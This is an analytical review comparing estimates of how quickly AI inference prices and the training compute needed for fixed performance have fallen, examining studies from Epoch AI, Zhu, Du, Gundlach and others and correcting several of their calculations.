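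Erol and colleagues tracked the lowest expected cost of a correct answer as ten models came out between May 2024 and February 2025. This cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME questions. Gundlach and colleagues convert these figures to annual declines of 24.5× and 3.2×, but this overstates how fast the total cost fell. Erol and colleagues fitted the curve a·e^(−bt) + c, where c is a cost floor, and their halving times describe only the part above that floor. They also started from the cost of hiring a human expert, so some of the decline comes from replacing a person with a model rather than from models getting cheaper. On simpler arithmetic and knowledge questions, the cost dropped sharply with the earliest models and then levelled off.

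*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, provides the longest and most recent series. It measures the cost of completing a task on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Unlike the 2025 study, it includes reasoning models at various effort settings. Since 2023 the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). Costs fell by 39–43% a quarter for games and puzzles and by 50–52% for mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

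Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, write that AI has become cheaper six times faster than computing power did. The comparison only works on a log scale, where it means that the price of AI halves in one-sixth of the time. A 13-fold annual fall is a halving every 3.2 months, which implies a halving about every 19 months for computing, close to the popular version of Moore's law. They describe the AI trend as covering five years, but the measured data start in 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the earlier part is an extrapolation. The computing series stops in 2001.

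The price in Roodman and Bye's chosen example fell much faster than the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than eighteen months later for $0.0004. That is a 725-fold drop, or more than 80× a year. The start date is doubtful, since Roodman and Bye put o3's release on 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released o3-mini. The example still suggests that changes in token use can lower the price of a task as well as raise it. Even after its price cut, Luna's input price was only 50 times lower than o3's $10 per million tokens, so Luna most likely also answered with far fewer tokens.

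### Average prices instead of the lowest

Price series that track only the cheapest model leave out most of the market. Two economists examined a wider range of prices, and both found much slower declines.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 60 launch prices and price changes from 2020 to 2026 into three market tiers and fitted an exponential decline to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier, every 1.55 years (18.6 months) in the middle tier and every 3.59 years among flagship models. The middle tier's rate almost exactly matches the cycle in the Moore's law claim, but this is not good evidence for the claim, because Du defined the tiers mainly by price. The models in a tier can therefore become more capable from year to year, and a model that becomes cheap enough moves down a tier. The sorting is also inconsistent. The middle tier nominally runs from $0.50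 to $5 per million input tokens, yet its fitted line starts at about $60 because it includes GPT-3 and GPT-4. The time trend accounts for only 31% of the variation in log prices in that tier, 19% in the economy tier and 3% among flagships.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how token prices changed after controlling for ability. Zhu estimated a capability scale from 64 benchmarks and matched it to 21,024 list prices. A hedonic regression, the standard method for adjusting computer prices for quality, then estimated the price of a model of given ability in each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at fixed ability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). That is a factor of 1.7 a year, or a halving every 16 months.

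Almost none of this decline came from price cuts. Models already on sale became only 7% cheaper a year, and the average list price rose a little. The price of ability fell because new models could do more for similar money. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. A statistical agency that followed the same products from month to month, as agencies often do for software, would have missed most of the decline.

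Zhu also tested whether leaked test questions distort the measurement. Six of the benchmarks that tie the scale together showed signs of contamination, so newer models may have trained on the questions. Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged but cut the estimated decline, in one version from 2.4× to 1.5× a year. Leaked questions can distort any series that tracks a fixed level of performance in this way.

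### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What it prices | Period | Models | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens | 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest at each score, no reasoning models | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| WeirdML | Tasks | mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Cheapest at each score | about 64× |
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answers | May 2024 to February 2025 | Cheapest of ten models or a human expert | 3.2× and 24.5×, above a floor |
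| Roodman | Tasks | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest at each score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs | April 2024 to November 2025 | Price-performance frontier | 4.7× to 11.7× |
| Zhu | Tokens | January 2025 to July 2026 | All models with scores | 1.7× |
| Du | Tokens | 2020 to 2026 | Tiers, ability not fixed | 1.2× to 1.9× |

How fast the price falls seems to depend heavily on how long a level of ability has been available. Roodman and Emberson found that the cost of a new record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first (75× a year), but by only 32% a quarter after two years (4.7× a year), according to Hindustan Times. A study that follows recent records for a few months will therefore find a far steeper decline than one that follows an old score for years, even if both measure correctly. This is consistent with the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' highest and lowest score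 bands, and it suggests that Epoch AI's 900× figure reflects an early decline that later slows. Three of the five benchmarks show the slowdown clearly. Even the slower rate is much faster than a halving every eighteen months.

In the early data, measuring the price per token rather than the cost per task made less difference than one might expect. Epoch AI recalculated six of its trends using the cost of the whole evaluation, and the largest change was in a trend where the price fell 200× a year instead of 400×. But the study excluded reasoning models, which vary the most in how many tokens they generate.

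Since 2025, the price per task may have fallen much faster than the price per token. Besides the average, Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, as the other studies do. For models above the January 2025 median, the lowest price per token fell only 1.6× a year, halving every eighteen months. Above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3× a year. Roodman's estimate of 13× a year covers much of the same period but measures the price per task. If both are right, most of the recent savings at a fixed score have come from models that need fewer tokens, not from cheaper tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price per task directly and could not establish a decline, but token counts were available for only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman and Emberson's cost frontier, too few for the test to contradict their result.

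Averages also depend on how much weight each model gets. Zhu's main index gives unused and popular models equal weight. A similar index, covering 56 models with usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, fell 7× a year with equal weights and about 21× a year when Zhu weighted models by the tokens customers bought. The sample is small, but it suggests that customers switch quickly to models that offer good value, so the averages that show slower price declines understate what active buyers have gained.

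To estimate what a task will cost next year, the most relevant data series track the cost of doing the task with the cheapest model that is good enough. The broadest of these suggest that the cost falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. The slow declines in price per token matter more to a customer who is tied to one kind of model and uses a steady number of tokens.

### What made prices fall

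The price of running a model can fall because chips get cheaper, the model needs less computation, or the seller accepts a smaller margin. Accounts of falling prices often attribute all three effects to technical progress.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate them by looking at open-weight models. Competition among hosts should keep these models' prices near cost, so a fall in price should mostly reflect a fall in cost. On the frontier, the price of a given score from open-weight models fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on the mock AIME, against 5.3× and 11.7× for all models. They attribute the faster fall in closed models' prices to shrinking margins. They then divided the open-weight figures by the yearly improvement in chips and got about 3.2× on GPQA Diamond and 3.3× on the AIME. They call this algorithmic progress, meaning a fall in the computation needed for the same performance.

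Gundlach and colleagues made a small error in dividing by 1.43, which is correct if the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year (1 / 0.7). The figure of around 30% in the title of their source, a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, is the annual gain in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3 and a cost reduction of only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 raises the estimate of algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond from 3.2× to 3.5× a year. This change is small compared with the 90% interval, which runs from 1.7× to 7.4× after the same correction. Using Epoch AI's newer chip estimate of 1.49× would lower the figure to 3.1×.

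The factors multiply, so the corrected breakdown looks like this:

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all frontier models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Gap between all models and open-weight models | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper chips | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Remainder, algorithmic progress | 3.5× | 3.6× |

On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the price decline on science questions and half of the decline on mathematics. Better chips account for 16% and 11%, respectively. If better chips had been the only cause, prices would have halved about every 32 months, which is slower than Moore's law.

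The remainder is uncertain because it depends on restricting the comparison to frontier models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, which chips alone could explain. The gap on mathematics is also uncertain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap widely. As outside support, the paper cites a measurement showing that energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 on constant hardware. If that gain took two years, it is only about 1.8× a year, which supports a slower rate.

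Dividing by the price of raw computing may also miss part of what chips contribute. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved at running models by more than their gain in arithmetic speed, so some of the remainder in recent years could come from better hardware.

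An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues needed no hardware adjustment because it priced old and new open-weight models at mid-2025 rates, when every host could use the same generation of chips. The lowest price for an open-weight model within each band of scores fell by 7× to 28× a year, with an average of about 12×. A regression on all the models with middling scores gave a decline of only 3× to 4× a year. They also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so users of reasoning models, who pay mostly for output, benefit less.

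Much of the algorithmic progress consists of getting the same performance from a smaller model. The cost of producing a token depends heavily on how many parameters the model uses for it. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, which Du counts as an 18-fold saving in computation per token. Developers also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation makes existing abilities cheap very quickly, but somebody has to build the large model first, and the small model's price doesn't include that cost.

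Falling profit margins probably explain many of the sudden price drops. A company that is alone in offering some ability can charge well above cost until a rival matches it. Roodman and Emberson explain the fast early declines in their data the same way. For example, OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models had reflected market power rather than cost. Using a statistical test, Du also finds that the sharpest break in prices came in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and DeepSeek started a price war with a model at $0.14.

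Du nevertheless attributes the entire cost reduction to technology, with about 104% coming from productivity and −0.9% from chips. The productivity figure is a residual, the part of the decline that measured inputs such as chips do not explain, so it includes lower margins as well as better software. It therefore can't show that software caused the decline, and attributing the whole decline to technology is hard to reconcile with Du's evidence of a price war.

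## Training compute for a fixed level of performance, estimated from past models

The price of using a model doesn't measure what it cost to train. Developers rarely publish their training budgets, so most researchers track training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If the compute needed for a given score falls, the cause is better methods or data. Cheaper chips lower the cost of training further.

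Since 2020, researchers have used records of past models to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling. Their central estimates of the halving time range from two to 16 months.

### Image recognition

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains how OpenAI reached its 16-month figure. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of a standard set of photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs from public code and counted the operations each needed to match that accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass, so it took 44 times less compute. Moore's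 law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

The 44-fold gain depends partly on when AlexNet's training stopped. Training ran for 90 passes through the data, but the model had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, though the halving time would have lengthened by less than two months.

The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They thought an "algorithmic Moore's Law" was possible but left the question open. They also suspected that the 44-fold estimate was too low, because a series that starts with the first program to reach a level leaves out the advances that made that level reachable. For instance, scaling up an older game-playing program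 to match AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used statistics instead of retraining models. They estimated how much accuracy rises with extra compute and how much it rises each year when compute stays the same. Comparing the two effects, they found that better methods take about nine months to raise accuracy as much as doubling compute would, with a 95% interval from under 4 months to 25 months. The interval includes the other image-recognition estimate of 16 months, so the two are compatible.

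### The eight-month estimate for language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to text. It uses data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with a known publication date, parameter count, amount of training data and score on one of three standard text collections. The score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The natural logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, L.

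They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss from a model's size and training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make a model perform as if it were larger and had trained on more data:

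effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Here a and b are the yearly rates of progress for model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up:

halving time in years = ln 2 / (a + b)

The researchers compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted data not used in the fit. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. Its published coefficients give a = 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.059 and b = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.9. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to using a model 1.06 times larger and 2.46 times as much data, or 2.6 times as much compute. The halving time is 0.693 / 0.959 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

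Ho and colleagues refitted the model to many random resamples of the data and reported a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Small differences in halving time compound quickly, as the table shows for a training run that needs 1,000 units of compute today.

| Halving time | Annual factor | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 6.3× | 4 units |
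| 8.4 months | 2.7× | 51 units |
| 14.3 months | 1.8× | 175 units |

Even the slowest of these rates is faster than a halving every eighteen months. But in a February 2026 review of the field, Epoch AI recalculated the interval with updated data and got a wider one, 1.5× to 64× a year, around the same central estimate. At 1.5× a year, compute halves about every 20 months, so this study alone no longer rules out an eighteen-month halving time.

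The estimate of total progress is also more reliable than the estimates of its parts. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero, though their values seem to imply that almost all the progress came from data. In the resamples, a high value for one tends to come with a low value for the other, so their sum is much more certain than the split between them. The model also can't separate the effect of using data better from the effect of higher-quality data.

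### More compute against better methods

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Together, these amount to a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, the compute needed to get the same results with the old methods. On a log scale, added compute accounts for 58% of the increase.

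The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. In their data, Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold reduction in compute, because nobody had trained the old designs with close to modern amounts of it. The figure is also sensitive to the halving time. At 8.4 months, nine years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 7,400.

A second calculation estimated how much of the improvement in perplexity from one model to another came from scale and how much from better methods. It used Shapley values, which average the effect of each factor over every order in which the factors could be added. From a 2012 model to GPT-3, larger models and datasets accounted for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. From an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, better methods accounted for only 7%. The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models.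 Ho and colleagues estimated that introducing it improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute (3.3 to 45.7), or about two years of ordinary progress.

Over this period, the best language models improved mainly because developers trained them with more compute, even though the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was falling quickly.

### "Capabilities doubling every 5 to 14 months"

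In April 2024 Ethan Mollick wrote in *What just happened, what is happening next* that, on the best current estimates, which came from the study by Ho and colleagues, the capabilities of large language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Days later, Marcus pointed out in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that the study had measured the compute needed for a given level of performance and had not shown that capabilities were doubling. The "5 to 14 months" was also the rounded confidence interval around a single estimate of eight months, not a range of speeds at which different abilities improve.

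In the study's fitted model, large increases in effective compute produce small reductions in loss. The loss is roughly proportional to effective compute raised to the power −1/20, so doubling effective compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. A year of better methods lowers perplexity by around 10%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much effective compute. At one doubling every 8.4 months, better methods alone would take 14 years to achieve that.

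A small fall in loss can make a large practical difference, for instance if a model goes from usually failing a task to usually passing it. The study therefore doesn't show that capabilities grew slowly, either.

Marcus also argued that progress had flattened since GPT-4, based on small gains on MMLU and a word puzzle. Later results contradicted this. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, and by 2025 OpenAI's best models scored more than twice that.

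The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly converts the same interval to a roughly 2- to 6-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency each year, which reduces the compute needed for equivalent performance.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute to train the first model that scores 50 on some test. A year later, a rival matches that score with 50 units, so the compute needed has fallen 20-fold. This is called catch-up progress, and researchers can measure it directly from models' release dates, scores and estimates of their training compute.

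The first company couldn't necessarily use another 1,000 units now to train a model that would have taken 20,000 units with last year's methods. Such progress at the frontier would be 20-fold, but it is much harder to measure because nobody uses 20,000 units to train a model with outdated methods just for comparison. Researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

Catching up can be faster because later developers can learn from the model they are trying to match. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. That is a reduction of more than 30-fold, excluding the compute used to train BERT. Developers also don't learn how to build a model better than BERT by imitating it.

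Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, while how soon more capable models arrive depends on progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues' equation uses one rate for both because it assumes that a year of better methods multiplies effective compute equally for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports retraining experiments, casts doubt on that assumption.

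### The estimate of 60-fold a year

The fastest well-known estimate is for catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. For each of several scores, he fitted a line through the record lows in the compute used to reach it, as Epoch AI had done with prices.

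A weighted average of the slopes gave a fall in training compute of about 60× a year, or a halving every two months. The median slope gave 16× a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to the highest scores, which had very short records.

The gap between 60× and 16× comes largely from one score. At 45 points on the index, the compute needed fell at a rate of 30,000× a year. That series covers only seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, and methods cannot have improved that much in a week. The median is the better summary because it barely changes when this score is removed, while the weighted average falls from 57× (before rounding) to about 25×.

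One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely regarded as inefficient for their ability, accounted for the results. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so the two models explain only part of the high average.

Missing models are harder to correct for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training compute, so many of their models are absent from the data. For example, OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, adding it would lower the starting point of that series and make the measured fall in compute less steep. But if an efficient closed model is missing from the end of a series, the measured fall is too slow.

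Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show another complication. The newer one used about a tenth of the training compute, came out seven and a half months later and scored higher, which implies that the training compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 40 a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and writes many more tokens per answer, so it costs more to run. Inference therefore uses some of the compute saved in training. Newer models may also do better on the index because their developers trained them for similar tests.

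Scher forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Both this forecast and the median of 16× fit the evidence better than the 60× in the title.

### Epoch AI's review

In February 2026, a researcher who had worked on the eight-month estimate reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. The central estimates in the review had the training compute needed for a given level of language-model performance falling by 3× to 20× a year. Most of the estimates mainly cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which includes teaching a model to reason step by step, is harder to study because developers publish little about how much compute it takes.

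The review also lists two other estimates from 2025, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined many benchmarks into one capability score and measured how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same score. Among the models with the most efficient methods for their date, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 9 a year (3 to 40), faster than in the main analysis.

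| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Mostly pre-training | 16× (median), 20× (forecast) | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

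The last two intervals are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. Epoch AI's best guess is the personal judgement of the review's author, who joked about how easily it might change.

The two main methods have different weaknesses. Fitting a line through the models that reached each score with the least compute needs few assumptions, but each line has only a handful of points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models to a full year gives a 244-million-fold fall in compute (5^12), which is clearly meaningless. Statistical models like the one in Ho and colleagues' study use more of the data but depend on their assumptions. That study assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false, and that the true rate of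 progress could be as little as one-ninth of the estimate, or considerably higher. At one-ninth of the rate, the compute needed for a given score would halve only about every six years.

The review still concludes that a fall of several-fold a year is likely, partly because of its simplest evidence, a comparison of two OpenAI models. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU. Given how MMLU scores rise with compute in OpenAI's other models, the difference implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. Even the low end is faster than a halving every eighteen months. However, the comparison uses only one test, and later models may have seen its questions in training.

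A rate of 10× a year is harder to accept over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. The author suggested that much of it came from better data, including text written by other models, and that some improvements save more compute as models get larger. If data matters this much, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the trend.

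### Agreement between different measurements

Several of the lower estimates are close together, which makes them look more certain than they are. Steven Byrnes raises this objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He gives three examples, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They differ in other ways besides whether they concern training or inference, and he thinks each has a separate explanation.

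Byrnes thinks the 8-month estimate by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact of growing scale. Suppose the transformer's advantage over older designs is ten times larger in a 2025-sized model than in a 2018-sized one. If developers only made transformers larger during those years, the method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though the algorithms had not changed.

The 6-month figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects double counting. When a company adds chips, the share of computing time that does useful work might drop from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei may treat that recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although the figure for compute growth already counts the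 new chips as fully used. Byrnes admits he has never trained a language model. Amodei may also have meant that the rate is fourfold now but was lower before.

The 7½-month figure is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from inference prices. Byrnes accepts it but credits most of it to distillation.

Byrnes also gives an example of a fall in cost that is close to the 8-month estimate of compute savings but doesn't confirm it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project equals GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. That is a 600-fold fall in cost, or a halving every nine months. Byrnes's rough guess is that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from running the hardware more efficiently, 5× from better learning methods and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. Together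 they make 40×, a halving every 16 months.

### Pooling the estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combines four estimates into one. It examines whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate with no further growth in compute or staff. In its model, one condition for this is that efficiency grows faster than research effort, whose growth Tadepalli puts at 0.86 log points a year. Growth of g log points a year means multiplying by e^g each year.

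| Estimate | Log points a year | Annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, from prices | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Retraining experiments, excluding gains that grow with scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, or 2.5× a year, which just exceeds the growth in research effort. But with equal weights it would be 0.79, and the condition would fail. Tadepalli gave inference prices half the weight because his model depends on the efficiency of running AI systems, not of training them. That makes sense for his purpose, but it means the average is not an estimate of how fast training compute falls for a fixed level of performance.

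Tadepalli notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and calls them the largest source of uncertainty in his results. Yet he also says in his appendix that the training and inference estimates agree. The top three rows do agree, but they measure different things, so Byrnes's objection applies to them too.

The pooled range of 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5× to 7.5× a year, is probably too narrow. Tadepalli averaged the uncertainty within each study but didn't add the disagreement between studies, so the range entirely leaves out the lowest estimate, which has a sixth of the weight. He also used the original interval from Ho and colleagues rather than the wider one that Epoch AI published in February. With the wider interval, the same method would give about 1.4× to 12× a year, which includes both a halving every eighteen months and Epoch AI's best guess of 10×.

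## Experiments that retrain older designs

Records of past models can't show which change in method saved compute. A new model is usually larger than the last one, trained on different text and built with several new techniques at once, so a statistical fit has to divide the credit by assumption. In an experiment, researchers can train the same model twice, change one component and keep the rest the same. The saving from that component is called its compute-equivalent gain:

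gain = compute the old version needs / compute the new version needs, for the same performance

Hans Gundlach and six colleagues ran such experiments to find out whether the known improvements in method add up to the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated from past models. They published *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025 and revised it a year later.

### Replacing one component at a time

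The team started with a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and trained it on 20 tokens of web text per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 operations. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached.

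| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range | From after each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
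| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains don't multiply. Undoing four of the post-2017 improvements together raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold rise implied by the separate results. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Tests of single components therefore tend to exaggerate what each one contributed.

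The team also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of model that transformers replaced. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens, whereas a transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, so all the tested improvements together reduced compute by a factor of less than 10.

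The experiments left out mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Published estimates of the efficiency gains from these are about 2×, 3× and 1.6×. Even if these gains all multiply with those the experiments measured, the total is only about 76×. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, that is 1.5× a year, which halves the compute needed for training every 21 months. For very small models, better methods therefore reduced training compute more slowly than the eighteen-month version of the claim requires.

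### Savings that grow with compute

The team attributes the gap to scale-dependent improvements, which are changes in method whose savings grow with the amount of training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that saves 2× in a run of 10^15 operations and 1,000× in a run of 10^25. If the saving grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, that factor is 1.86.

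| Compute used with the new method | Saving | Compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2× | 2 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 13× | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| 10^21 | 83× | 8.3 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 | 1,000× | 10^28 |

Suppose a large developer adopts this method and then increases its training compute tenfold every year for ten years. Anyone comparing its models with the old method would see the saving grow 1.86-fold a year, which looks like a halving time of 13 months, although nobody has invented anything since the first year. A small developer that stays at 10^15 operations gets a one-time saving of 2×.

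The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance doesn't keep falling in this example either. Matching the old method's run of 2 × 10^15 operations takes 10^15 operations in both the first year and the tenth. The saving grows only for more capable models, which would have needed too much compute to train the old way. Scale-dependence alone therefore can't explain estimates like MIRI's, which track a fixed score.

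### From small runs to the frontier

To see whether the gains depended on scale, the team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million. They estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9, subtracted that amount from each loss, and fitted a power law to the best runs above 10^16 operations. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4, but the advantage of a modern transformer over a 2017-style one hardly changed with scale.

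They found a second scale-dependent improvement by calculation, without retraining any models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put more of any extra compute into parameters than into data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two approaches perform about equally well at 10^20 operations, according to Forethought, but the newer one does better in larger runs.

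The team then extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the frontier in 2023.

| Source of saving, 2012 to 2023 | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725× | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Improvements that save the same at every scale | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the revised total on a log scale. The total works out to a saving of 2.1× a year, or a halving every 11 months. Under other assumptions, the total saving ranges from 485× to 35,860×, which gives halving times of 15 to 9 months. At the frontier, all of these rates are faster than a halving every 18 months.

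The revised total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, but the true gap is probably larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats 22,000× as the saving from 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues gave it for 2014 to 2023. If the halving time were eight months for all eleven years, the saving would be about 93,000×. The experiments account for 71% of that on a log scale.

Anson Ho, who led the study behind the eight-month estimate, partly accepts the explanation. In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, he wrote that the results support scale-dependence quite strongly, and that most existing estimates either assume there is none or have too little data to detect it. But he was wary of relying on one paper. Its LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so its conclusions about the frontier require extrapolating about five orders of magnitude. The rate at which the advantage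 grows could change over that range.

The extrapolation is fragile, since the largest component fell by half when the paper was revised. The LSTM results also depend on careful tuning, which few researchers have attempted at this scale. When the team stopped using dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. If changing other settings would help LSTMs as much, the transformer's true advantage is smaller than estimated.

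The 2023 "frontier" is also well below the largest training runs of its time, because it comes from a trend line through notable AI models of many kinds. By 2025 that line had reached only about 10^23 operations, while Forethought puts today's largest runs at around 10^26. If the fitted trends hold at that scale, the biggest developers have saved much more computation than the paper calculates.

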